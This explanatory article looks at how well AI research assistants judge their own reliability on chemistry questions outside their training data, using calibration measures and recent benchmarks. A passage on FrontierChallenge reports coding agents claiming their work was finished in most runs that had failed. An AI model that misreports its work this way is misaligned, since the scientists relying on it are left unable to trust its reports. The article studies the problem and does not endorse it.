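# Calibrated deference in AI research assistants working beyond their training data

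## What is the edge of an AI assistant's training data?

AI research assistants are language models, usually connected to search and software tools, that help scientists read the literature, analyse data and plan experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes them from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses each experiment and automated equipment carries it out, because a scientist using an assistant stays in charge. The assistants' models learn from a record of papers, patents, books and web pages, but scientists often ask about things outside that record. The edge of the training data is the region where the record is thin, absent or misleading for the question asked. An answer given there extrapolates a pattern from documented cases to a case outside them. Calibrated deference means passing the decision to a person or another system when,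 and only when, the chance that they will judge better justifies the time and effort of asking.

Suppose a medicinal chemist wants to attach an amide to an imidazo[1,5-a]pyridine, a pair of fused rings found in dyes and drug candidates. The chemist's starting ring carries a bromine atom, and the chemist asks an assistant for conditions for a Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, the standard palladium-catalysed way to replace the bromine with a nitrogen group. The request is harmless and the reaction is routine. Fitzner, Wuitschik and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 62,000 examples of it in *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?*. But when Sotnik, Stetsenko and colleagues (2026) searched for this ring in *Mapping Regioisomer-Dependent Buchwald–Hartwig C-N Coupling*, they found no peer-reviewed examples and only one patent, which described a reaction at an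 iodine atom that left the bromine unreacted.

The chemists tested six versions of the molecule that differ only in which carbon carries the bromine. They tried each with four nitrogen partners, ten ligands (molecules that tune the palladium) and two bases, in about 480 small reactions. With benzamide as the partner, XantPhos as the ligand and sodium tert-butoxide as the base, the yield was 80% when the bromine was at position 8 and 42% when it was at position 5. The best yield at position 6 was 27%, with a different ligand and a different base. At positions 1 and 3, the starting material often disappeared, but the chemists could not isolate any confirmed product. They ran each combination only once, so single yields are rough, but the spread is far too wide for that to explain it.

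Extrapolation did not always fail here. With morpholine as the partner, one ligand gave 78% or better at all four positions on the six-membered ring. But nobody could have predicted that morpholine would work well and benzamide would not. In *Pd-catalyzed C–C and C–N cross-coupling reactions…*, Mustière, Lagardère and colleagues (2022) found results much as hard to predict with another undocumented ring. Five sets of conditions from work on thiophene, the nearest documented relative, gave no product. A new ligand, a new solvent and more of the amine then brought the reaction to completion within two hours. With cyclopropylamine and ethanolamine, however, the same recipe only removed the bromine.

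A bad suggestion wastes bench time, which scientists are short of. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a September survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream, towards stages such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall pointed out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruitment through online panels may have brought in too many heavy users.

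### Four ways to fall outside the record

The simplest case is a question about something newer than the training cutoff, the date after which the developer collected no more text. Sotnik and colleagues published in July 2026, so a model trained on earlier text cannot have learned from their results, though an assistant with a search tool might find them. Older knowledge also becomes outdated. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained models on AstraZeneca's laboratory notebooks to predict which chemicals to add in this same coupling. The models reached about 90% accuracy when allowed three guesses, but they needed periodic retraining because chemists' habits changed over time.

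General-purpose models also have difficulty with recent chemistry. *RxnOptBench* (2026) is a test built from 552 tables of reaction conditions in papers published in 2025. In one task, each option is a complete set of conditions that chemists tried, and the model has to pick the one with the best outcome. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (since superseded) scored highest of twelve models on that task, with 36.8%, against 17.8% for random choice. Where the options differed in a single condition, such as the solvent, it scored 48.6%, against 36.5% for random choice. The difficulty should not all be attributed to the training cutoff, because some of the papers may have been in the training data, and without a matching set of older tables there is no way to tell how much of it comes from novelty.

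A question can also fall well before the cutoff and still have few sources. For years there were none on the imidazopyridine, and now there is only one new paper, so a chemist with a fifth nitrogen partner still has to extrapolate. Reading more does little to solve this problem. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* traces poor predictions on unfamiliar substrates to noisy notebooks and narrow datasets. The remedy was to run new experiments that an algorithm chose to widen the chemistry covered.

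Training data also lacks the failures that nobody published. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as a positive reaction bias, in which a model trained mostly on successes tends to predict success. The loss is worst in sparsely covered regions, where, according to *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, failed reactions do most to correct a model that is already extrapolating. Even the tables behind *RxnOptBench* hold only the attempts that chemists chose to disclose. This edge is worse than a plain gap because the record looks complete, even though it includes little trace of the failed recipes similar to the many that worked.

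When Sotnik and colleagues reacted the 5-bromo compound with aniline, four ligands used with sodium tert-butoxide gave no detectable product, even though most of the starting material was consumed. A database that logged only consumption would list all four as successes. Claims of no effect also became much rarer after ChatGPT's release, according to Evans's (2026) study of 39 million papers, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the drop, but no language model in the same study proposed a null hypothesis unprompted.

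Finally, some practical knowledge was never written down, so neither a later training cutoff nor a better search engine can recover it. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. Other details are merely tedious to record. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* lists reagent purification, mixing protocols and temperature ramps among the details that reaction datasets leave out.

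These edges call for different remedies. A search may settle the first problem, and a small experiment the second. For unpublished failures the best source may be a colleague's old notebook, and for unwritten practice it is someone who has done the work. The user needs to know which edge applies but can't tell from the text of an answer. A language model builds its reply a word fragment at a time, favouring continuations that resemble its training text, and chemists write nearly all their procedures in the same flat, assured tone. "XantPhos, sodium tert-butoxide, toluene, 100 °C" reads the same whether the training data contains a thousand close precedents or none. The model does compute probabilities, but a chat window does not normally show them, and they measure how likely the wording is rather than how likely the reaction is to work.

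### Answering, testing, deferring, refusing

Go back to the chemist with the bromine at position 6 and benzamide as the partner. The assistant has five options:

- Answer: name a ligand, a base, a solvent and a temperature.
- Answer with a flag: give the same recipe, and add that it comes from other rings because there is no published example on this one.
- Propose a test: suggest a plate of ten ligands and two bases, heated overnight, with a check for the product itself as well as for vanished starting material.
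- Defer: send the chemist to someone who has run couplings on similar rings, or to a specialised prediction tool.
- Refuse to extrapolate: decline to recommend anything. Researchers call this abstention when the reason is that the chance of error is too high.

Which of them is right depends on how much damage an error would do and how much a test or an hour of an expert's time would cost. In this case, running the plate would have turned up the 27% recipe, while the conditions that did so well at position 8 would have yielded almost nothing. A flag is not useful if the assistant attaches the same one to every answer, because the chemist learns nothing from it and soon stops reading it.

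Assistants refuse some requests because they don't know the answer and others because the request looks dangerous. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, groups the reasons for not answering by whether they lie in the query, the model's knowledge or human values. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) distinguishes requests a model cannot answer from those it should not answer, and places the training cutoff in the first category. Safety refusals belong in the second. Nothing about the imidazopyridine coupling puts it in that second category, so the only honest reason to refuse it is that the assistant doesn't know the answer.

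Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety can look identical to the user. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts to compare them. For instance, a request for a phone number is unanswerable if the person is fictional and improper if the person is real and the number private. Each set also included two similar prompts that the model should answer. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six small open models. Classifiers trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless counterparts also identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of refusal therefore share some internal mechanisms in these models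 but are not the same, and training that targets one may well disturb the other. A chemist who is told "I can't help with that" may not know whether rewording the request would help or whether the only way to get an answer is to run the plate.

### Calibration and discrimination

To choose among these responses, an assistant needs some estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Call that estimate its confidence, a number c between 0 and 1. The assistant is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns confidence c, a share c turns out correct:

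P(correct | confidence c) = c

The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share correct and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n_b in its bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here is an invented example, with 100 suggested sets of reaction conditions in three bins.

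| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.08. The model is somewhat overconfident, since its average confidence is 0.69 and 61 of its 100 answers are correct. Before the ECE can be calculated, somebody has to mark each answer right or wrong, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that forcing free-form answers into two categories discards real differences between them. For example, a chemist who needs a few milligrams to test might consider a recipe with a 27% yield correct, but a manufacturer would not.

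Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scores' absolute level. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often someone would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The example has 61 × 39 = 2,379 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,370 of them, and 709 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is about 0.72.

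Calibration can improve without any change in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Relabeling the top bin 0.80 and the middle bin 0.50 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the bins stay in the same order. For this reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) favors AUROC for confidence expressed in words, where the scale is often inaccurate.

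A second model could get the same 61 answers right but assign a confidence of 0.61 to all 100. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. However, its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence scores would be useless for deciding which suggestions to test first. With the first model, a chemist could act only on the suggestions in the top bin and be right 80% of the time, though they would miss 21 of the 61 good ones.

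A model that withholds doubtful answers to reduce errors can also lose many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the published results it reviews. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% this way, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers. That loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no method the paper reviews reaches on knowledge-heavy questions.

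Average calibration can also hide the edge completely. Suppose a model gives 50 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 45 are correct. It gets 44 of the 45 questions about well-documented rings right, but only one of the five about rings like the imidazopyridine. Its calibration across the 50 answers is perfect, yet a chemist who asks about an undocumented ring will see "90% confident" on an answer with a one-in-five chance of being correct.

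## How well do models know the limits of their chemistry?

ChemBench is the best-known test of what language models know about chemistry and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. Kevin Jablonka's group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena released it in 2024, and Mirza and colleagues published the results in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. It has 2,788 questions with known answers. The researchers wrote 1,039 of them by hand or took them from exams, olympiads and textbooks, and derived the other 1,749 from databases of hazard labels, oxidation states, spectra and similar facts. All but 244 are multiple choice, and a partly correct answer counts as wrong.

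One of ChemBench's creators points out in Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that a score of 50% could be impressive or terrible, depending on what a chemist would get. The group therefore recruited 19 chemists, most of them doctoral students, to answer questions from a subset of 236. The questions store molecules as SMILES strings (ethanol is CCO), but the chemists saw them as drawings. On some questions they could also use web search and drawing software, which most of the models did not have. Even so, OpenAI's o1-preview got nearly twice as many right as the best chemist.

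The models were strongest on textbook material. GPT-4 scored 71% on a German certification exam about restricted chemicals, while the chemists scored 3% on the part they saw. The models did much worse on toxicity, safety and analytical chemistry. For example, o1-preview correctly counted the signals in a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum 22% of the time. The count depends on the molecule's symmetry. Benzene's six hydrogen atoms give a single signal because they all have identical surroundings, which is much harder to see in the string c1ccccc1 than in a drawing.

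Models that did well on other tasks were often no better than chance at predicting which of two molecules chemists would prefer in early drug screening. PaperQA2, a system that searches the literature before answering, still lacked facts that appear only in specialised databases.

All of these models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The findings on confidence are less dated, because few chemistry tests since then have measured confidence.

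### Confidence on a scale from 1 to 5

Mirza and colleagues asked several of the strongest models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. This method works with any model that returns text, including commercial ones that don't expose their internal probabilities. A rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a specific probability, so the ratings can be used to measure discrimination but not strict calibration.

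For most models, confidence ratings had no meaningful relationship to correctness. On questions about chemical safety, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1.0 to the one it answered correctly and 4.0 to the six it answered incorrectly. A chemist who relied on those ratings would have trusted the six wrong answers over the right one. Seven questions is a very small sample, though, and people tend to pick out cases like this because they are striking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on average, but on hazard pictograms its mean rating was 2.0 for correct answers and 1.83 for incorrect ones, a gap too small to act on.

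Körner's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* reports Jablonka's account that the chemists sometimes admitted they could not answer with certainty. They also hesitated over NMR questions, where the models gave clear answers that contained basic mistakes. A colleague's hesitation is useful because the person asking then knows to check elsewhere. The models' ratings did not provide that warning, even on questions the models usually got wrong.

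### Common molecules and complicated ones

An assistant with useless confidence ratings might still be safe to use if chemists could guess where it would fail. Molecular complexity does not seem to help them guess, since Mirza and colleagues found no correlation between indicators of it and the models' accuracy. They suspected that accuracy depends on how close a question is to the models' training data. If so, how hard a question looks to a chemist would be a poor guide to whether a model will get it right, because the model may do well on an intricate drug that thousands of papers discuss and badly on a small molecule that almost nobody has made.

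A missing correlation is weak evidence for this, however. The correlation would also be missing if the model failed on simple and complex molecules alike, or if the complexity index didn't capture what makes a question hard. A better test would vary rarity and complexity separately, using pairs of equally complex molecules, one common in the training text and one rare, and pairs of equally common molecules, one simple and one complex. Accuracy that fell with rarity but not with complexity would point to recall, and the opposite result would point to reasoning.

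Outsiders can't run exactly that test on the leading models, because the developers keep their training data private. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Déjà Vu*, tested for recall by examining the digits of numerical answers from 22 models on 12 datasets of molecular properties. A good chemist can estimate a solubility roughly, but the third digit of a published measurement usually lies within the noise, so nobody can work it out from the structure. The researchers counted the answers with the right first digit (m₁) and those that also had the right second digit (m₂). When the digits are evenly spread, somebody who knows only the distribution of the published values gets a ratio m₂/m₁ of about 9.5%. A model with a much higher ratio is probably retrieving the values.

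The models retrieved values, mostly from five of the datasets. On one dataset, a model's median error was 0.020 kcal/mol, far smaller than the default experimental uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol. Retrieval tended to be stronger in datasets whose molecules appear more often in open collections of training text, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is good support for the idea that closeness to the training data matters, but it rests on twelve datasets, and within a single dataset Busch and colleagues could not separate familiarity from molecule size. They also found that a higher reasoning setting increased the number of model–dataset combinations with significant retrieval from 47 to 89 out of 264, so a long chain of reasoning does not prove that the model worked the answer out.

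Retrieval is fine when a chemist wants a published solubility. It becomes a problem when there is no value to retrieve and the model uses one from the most similar molecule instead. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* by hiding the target molecule's name and structure. They gave four models a related molecule and a verbal description of the change that turns it into the target. In a separate check, the models reconstructed the target from this description with 86% to 100% accuracy, so they had the information they needed.

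The researchers then told the models the known result for the related molecule. In two tasks on biological activity, half of the pairs shared a result and half did not. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on every pair that shared a result and wrong on every pair that did not, which is the score it would get by copying that result. When the researchers replaced the true result with a false one, Claude Opus 4.8 switched 91% of its predictions to match, while DeepSeek V4 Pro switched 36%.

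Some of this borrowing is reasonable. Nobody told the models that the labels were false, and chemists also start from the nearest documented case. The test also included far more pairs with opposite results than a chemist would normally meet. But while copying the nearest case works for more familiar questions, it often fails at the edge of the training data, as Mustière and colleagues found when five sets of thiophene conditions gave no product on their ring.

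One task used data from 3,600 published Buchwald–Hartwig experiments, the same kind of coupling as in the imidazopyridine example. Even when shown the complete reaction, the four models mispredicted yields by 32 to 56 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean yield every time would have given an average error of 22 points. Even the smallest of the models' average errors was larger than the difference between the 27% yield of the recipe at position 6 and no product.

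### Uneven progress since ChemBench

Newer models are better at chemistry, but the improvement has been uneven. Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence* reports that GPT-5 scored 70% in 2025 on ChemIQ, a set of generated questions about molecular structure. It was nearly perfect in four of the eight categories but answered only 3 of 50 questions about two-dimensional NMR correctly, the same as the older o3-mini. Georgia Tech's *AI Falls Short on 'Simple' Chemistry Tasks, New Study Finds* reports that GPT-5 was the best model tested, with 86.2% on recognising features of a molecular structure but only 43% on generating a structure from a description. Chemists find tasks like these intuitively easy and already have software that does them, so an assistant should use that software.

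The Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) benchmark gives the most detailed picture of these strengths and weaknesses. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) broke real research projects into 43 recurring scenarios, such as predicting a reaction's product or working out a structure from its spectrum. They wrote or collected 1,125 questions, 276 of them in chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best chemistry score, 0.60, at a time when GPT-5 scored 0.86 on a widely used set of graduate-level science questions.

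The average leaves out most of what a chemist would want to know. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to its starting materials) but 0.23 on deducing structures from NMR spectra. A laboratory could use a table of such scores to decide which jobs to give an assistant. Such a table would not have helped with the imidazopyridine, because palladium couplings are among the best-documented reactions in chemistry and the difficulty came from one particular ring.

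A chemist who checks one model's answer against another's may miss errors that both models make. Across chemistry scenarios, the scores of the top models from four companies were strongly correlated (above 0.8 for every pair). On 4 of 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks (porous crystals of metal and organic parts), all four models made the same mistake. Song and colleagues attribute such overlaps to similar training data. An error in the answer key would also make good models appear to fail together, although an expert panel reviewed every question. Either way, agreement among four models is much weaker evidence than agreement among four chemists with separate experience.

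The same researchers had models run eight simulated research projects and found that question scores did not reliably predict the results. No model was good at questions about transition metal complexes, yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the most polarisable complex among 1.37 million within 100 suggestions, because a simulator scored every round and they could correct course. In retrosynthesis, by contrast, models with high scores on single steps often produced invalid molecules or reactions when they had to plan a complete route, and the older GPT-4o did best. Weak knowledge did less harm where feedback was quick, which is a reason to propose a test rather than argue about the answer.

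Training a model specifically on chemistry has not reliably fixed the problem. In *RxnOptBench*, two such models, ChemLLM and ChemDFM, picked the best complete set of reaction conditions about 21% of the time, little better than random choice. Both are weaker models in general, so this is little evidence of what the same training would do for a leading one. General-purpose models chose better when the question included a few related experiments with mediocre yields, so results from the reaction at hand are apparently more useful than a label taken from a similar reaction.

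Two tests from November 2026 suggest that newer models still have this problem. *ChemInsight* (2026) links 203 difficult questions into 50 bundles to test how far models get through multi-step problems, and reports consistently low scores even for recent reasoning models. *Crucible* (2026) has models run chemistry software and predict outcomes. For one palladium-catalysed reaction, GLM-5.3 noted that an isoxazole additive might poison the catalyst, but set this aside as "speculative" and predicted a yield of 80%, when the measured yield was 0.5%.

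That model identified the right problem but did not take it into account. In the same test, every model's average predicted yield was higher than the average measured yield. A record with too few failed reactions would produce this bias, though the test does not isolate the cause. The direction of the error matters to a chemist as much as its size, because an assistant that overestimates yields mostly leads people to run bad experiments, whereas one that errs in both directions sometimes also talks them out of good ones.

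### Stated uncertainty in late 2026

The most useful recent results on confidence are in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, October 2026), which tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model was given 30 to 1,000 molecules with measured values, then predicted the value for a new molecule and stated an uncertainty, σ. The prompt defined σ so that the measurement should fall within one σ of the prediction about 68% of the time. For three of the four datasets, the researchers searched open training collections for the test molecules and found none.

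On these three datasets, the language models' stated uncertainty weakly predicted their actual error. The rank correlation between the two was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger uncertainties always went with larger errors, but even perfectly calibrated uncertainties would fall short of that, because a very uncertain prediction is sometimes right by luck. Conventional statistical models trained on the same molecules did about equally well by this measure. With only 30 examples, the best language model was also more accurate than all the conventional models.

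A chemist can use σ to decide which predictions to keep. On a set of antiviral compounds, with 60 or more examples, keeping only the half with the smallest σ typically cut the language models' error by 16–32%. Doing the same with TabPFN, a specialised model for tables of data, cut its error by 33–51%. An assistant with access to such a tool would often do better to report the tool's uncertainty than its own.

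Most of the models had partly memorised the fourth dataset, of water solubilities, so it shows how stated uncertainty changes when models can no longer rely on recall. If σ is the right size, the root-mean-square error divided by σ should be about 1. For Sonnet 5.5, this ratio was 0.42 on the 63 molecules whose published value at least one model had reproduced, so its stated uncertainty was more than twice as wide as it needed to be. On the 50 molecules whose value no model had reproduced, the ratio was 1.27, so its stated uncertainty was too narrow.

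The model stated smaller uncertainties for familiar molecules, but the difference was not nearly large enough. Pooling the two groups gives a ratio of about 0.90, which looks close to ideal and suggests that the uncertainties were slightly cautious. A laboratory that checked only the pooled figure would miss that the model was too confident about the molecules nobody could look up.

These molecules were still not very far from ones already measured. The researchers split each dataset at random, so a test molecule could share its core structure with the examples in the prompt. They also aimed to assess ranking rather than calibration, and the solubility figures are a by-product. The results don't show how σ would behave on a new ring system with no measured relatives.

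### Reports of finished work

An assistant that runs calculations also expresses confidence when it reports that the job is done. In *FrontierChallenge*, Su, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reports are reliable by giving twelve models 97 tasks, mostly in computational chemistry, analytical chemistry and materials, with ten from the life sciences. One task supplies a photograph of a chromatography plate from a Suzuki coupling, a palladium-catalysed reaction. The agent has to measure the spots, work out how far the reaction had progressed at five time points and recommend when to stop it. A run passes only if every required file, number and figure meets the task's criteria.

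The best systems passed 20 of the 97 tasks. Partial scores were much higher, averaging up to 87.9 out of 100, which means many failed runs had completed most of the task. In analytical chemistry, the best average was 87.6, but no system passed more than 4% of the tasks.

The researchers then examined the final messages of 970 runs that used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) claimed to be finished, as did about 109 (90.1%) of the 121 that passed. From these counts, a run that claimed to be finished had a 14.5% chance of having passed, compared with 12.5% for a run picked at random. Used to rank passing runs above failing ones, the claim has an AUROC of about 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

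The passing standard is strict, and the researchers identified claims of completion by their wording, so a message that said "complete" and then listed what was missing would still count as a claim. Neither point fully excuses the reports, because 61% of the runs that scored below 50 out of 100 also claimed completion. The developer, Apodex, included its own model in the comparison, but it ranked well down the list.

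Error messages were no better as a warning. At least one tool error occurred in 94% of the passing runs and 81% of the failing ones, perhaps because agents that keep working hit more errors and recover from them. In *Crucible*, too, all 14 models made mistakes in simulation tasks where every calculation had finished normally. *FrontierChallenge* graded how agents worked, and checking boundaries and reasoning about failure was the weakest of six skills in every system. A scientist who receives a finished analysis has to inspect the files, because neither the summary nor a clean log is much of a guide to their contents.

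### What an answer key leaves out

All of these tests have an answer key, so somebody has already done the experiment, run the calculation or written down the fact. Even the hardest questions are therefore inside the documented record or close to it. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) makes the related point about ChemBench that broad chemical competence differs from reliable behaviour in synthesis, which only direct tests of products, yields and routes can measure.

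Multiple-choice questions also always include a right answer. Sotnik and colleagues could not confirm a product under any of the conditions they tried when the bromine was at position 1 or 3 of the imidazopyridine. A question about the best conditions for these compounds would have no correct option, and a model that confidently picked one would be doing what the test had rewarded.

Good average calibration can hide failures at the edge of documented chemistry, even in a larger test with the same mix of questions. If 98% of the questions are about documented chemistry, the model's performance on the other 2% can change the overall share of correct answers by at most two percentage points. The only way to find out how well the model does at the edge is to collect questions from there and score them separately.

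Experiments that researchers have finished but not yet published can supply some questions that a model's training data doesn't answer. They are less useful for testing practical knowledge that nobody writes down, such as how a good solution looks just before the product precipitates, or which bottle of base has degraded. An evaluator can't check answers about these things against a database, so somebody has to test them at the bench or ask a person who already has.

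## Can models tell which experiments they can predict?

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., April 2026) tests models on experiments too recent for them to have read about. Specialists wrote 405 questions across 33 subfields, using results from papers published after 31 March 2025, a date the researchers chose to fall after the models' training cutoffs. Half the questions are about biology, and a quarter each are about chemistry and physics. Writing and checking them took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000.

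One chemistry question is about a catalyst, made of palladium nanoparticles on carbon, that releases hydrogen from a solution of sodium formate. It explains how the chemists made and tested the catalyst, then asks what X-ray measurements during the reaction will show about the role of palladium oxide. In the experiment, the formate solution quickly turned the oxide into palladium metal, so the oxide played no direct part in making hydrogen. An answer that makes this point counts as correct.

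The researchers asked 15 models the questions, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They turned web search off so that the models couldn't look up the results. A separate panel of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, answered the same questions. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts got 20% (82 of the 405).

These scores are low even for hard questions. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so random guessing would get roughly a quarter of them right, and the experts got only 27%. The models' accuracy fell further when they had to answer the same questions without the options, which is closer to what an assistant faces at work.

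### Rating the question as well as the answer

For each question, models and experts also rated their confidence in their answer, the question's difficulty, and the feasibility of answering it by reasoning alone, each from 1 to 5. A feasibility of 1 meant the question was impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and a 5 meant that answering without it was very feasible.

The experts' accuracy rose with their feasibility ratings, from about 5% at a rating of 1 to about 80% at a rating of 5. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. As with the confidence ratings in ChemBench, a chemist who acted only on a model's highest-rated predictions would have gained almost no accuracy.

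Sehwag and colleagues then sorted the models' answers by the experts' ratings instead of the models' own. The models were right more often on questions that the experts considered more feasible and less difficult. The models' own ratings did not identify which experiments the models were more likely to predict correctly.

The experts were no better than the stronger models at predicting results, so a person can be a good judge of when to trust a model without being able to predict better than it does. A chemist could look at twenty questions, pick out the few that seem answerable without an experiment, and give the model only those. That would take minutes, while checking all twenty predictions in the lab could take weeks.

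### How far to trust the experts' advantage

Part of this skill at rating might come from recognizing the type of question. The table compares the experts with Claude Opus 4.5 on the three types, before either had background notes.

| Question type | Questions | Experts: correct | Experts: mean feasibility | Opus 4.5: correct | Opus 4.5: mean feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 162 | 27% | 3.01 | 34% | 3.16 |
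| Open answer | 131 | 22% | 3.05 | 18% | 3.50 |
| Number | 112 | 9% | 2.39 | 14% | 2.00 |

Numerical questions are hard for everyone, and both the experts and the model rated them least feasible. This explains little of the experts' gap between 5% and 80%, because the gap between question types is far smaller. It may explain more of how well the experts' ratings separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, and comparing ratings within each question type would show how much. The model's ratings were also somewhat informative, since Opus 4.5 was right about half as often on numerical questions as on the rest and rated them less feasible. But it rated open questions most feasible and got only 18% of them right.

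The experts also seem to have had more information than the models. In one sample answer, an expert had to predict a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert answered 0.4, citing a 2021 paper that reported about 0.4 from the same detector, and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Judging whether a result is predictable depends largely on knowing whether a close precedent exists, and the models could not search for one. Experts also appear to have rated feasibility only once, after reading the background notes, since their average rating is identical with and without the notes. A fairer test would let the models search everything published before the target paper and then rate the question.

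The 80% figure is based on fewer than about 100 questions. The experts got 82 right in total, which would be about 80% of 100, but some of those were questions they hadn't rated 5. The direction of the trend is much more reliable than the exact percentage at the top.

Gemini 3 Pro graded the open answers against checklists written by experts, although it was also one of the models tested and scored highest overall. This is less of a concern than it may seem, because regrading with GPT-5.2 made no significant difference, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the experts on open answers (22.4% against 22.1%). Its lead came from the multiple-choice and numerical questions, which need no judge. The checklists are strict, though. One question about fear in mice has seven required points, and an answer that misses any of them counts as wrong. With partial credit, the experts would have averaged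 36% on the open questions and Gemini 3 Pro 38%.

In chemistry, the experts got 9 of 102 questions right (9%), compared with 26% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers tried to match experts to subfields, but the listed backgrounds of those who answered organic chemistry questions include zoology and educational technology. A panel of working synthetic chemists might have done better. The experts did rate chemistry as less feasible to predict than biology or physics, so they had some idea of how badly they were doing.

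Developers have since replaced all the leading models in this test. Newer models may rate their own predictions more accurately, but testing this would require new questions, because anything published in 2025 could now be in their training data.

### What background notes can and cannot fix

To test whether the models failed because they lacked facts, the specialists wrote background notes for each question, mostly from earlier studies that the target paper cited. The notes raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, with gains of 1.2 to 5.8 points for individual models. With the notes, the experts gave only three more correct answers out of 405. Most of what made these experiments hard to predict was not in the earlier literature, or at least not in the parts that the specialists thought relevant.

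The notes helped mainly by making the models more likely to use facts they had already learned. Sehwag and colleagues turned each note into a quiz question, and every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. They then gave each model only the notes for the questions it had missed. Most models did worse with this shorter list than with the full one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, scored 22.6% with no notes, 23.2% with the shorter list and 26.9% with the full list. A chemist who asks about an unusual coupling may therefore get a better answer by listing the relevant principles, even the basic ones.

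Models were much less reliable at writing these reminders themselves. Most did worse when they had to write their own background notes before answering than when they had no notes. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 19.8% to 15.0%, while its average confidence rose from 4.38 to 4.46. The strongest models avoided this problem. Gemini 3 Pro was almost unchanged and Claude Opus 4.5 improved by two points, so the harm may fade as models improve. Even so, a page of sensible chemistry before a prediction is a poor reason to believe the prediction.

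### Ranking experiments with tools and time

The models in *SciPredict* had to answer without tools. Chemists now use agents, which are models that can search the literature, install software and run calculations over many steps by themselves. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these abilities improve predictions. The benchmark, released in November, has 116 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In each task, the agent gets the full description of a set of experiments and has up to eight hours to rank them by a measured result.

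For example, in one task the agent has to rank 13 copper-catalysed reactions by yield. The reactions differ only in which base the chemists added. GPT-6 Astra worked on the task for 6.6 hours and revised its ranking twice before submitting it.

The researchers took 100 of the tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. Agents could search the web but had to avoid the source paper and results of the same kind, and the researchers checked the records of each run for signs that an agent had found the paper. The other 16 tasks use unpublished laboratory results, so no agent could look them up or remember them. The researchers tested thirteen configurations of twelve models, where a configuration is a model with its agent software and a setting for how long it reasons.

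They scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the measured order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Here is an invented example with four ligands, ranked from lowest yield to highest.

| Ligand | Measured yield | Measured rank | Predicted rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
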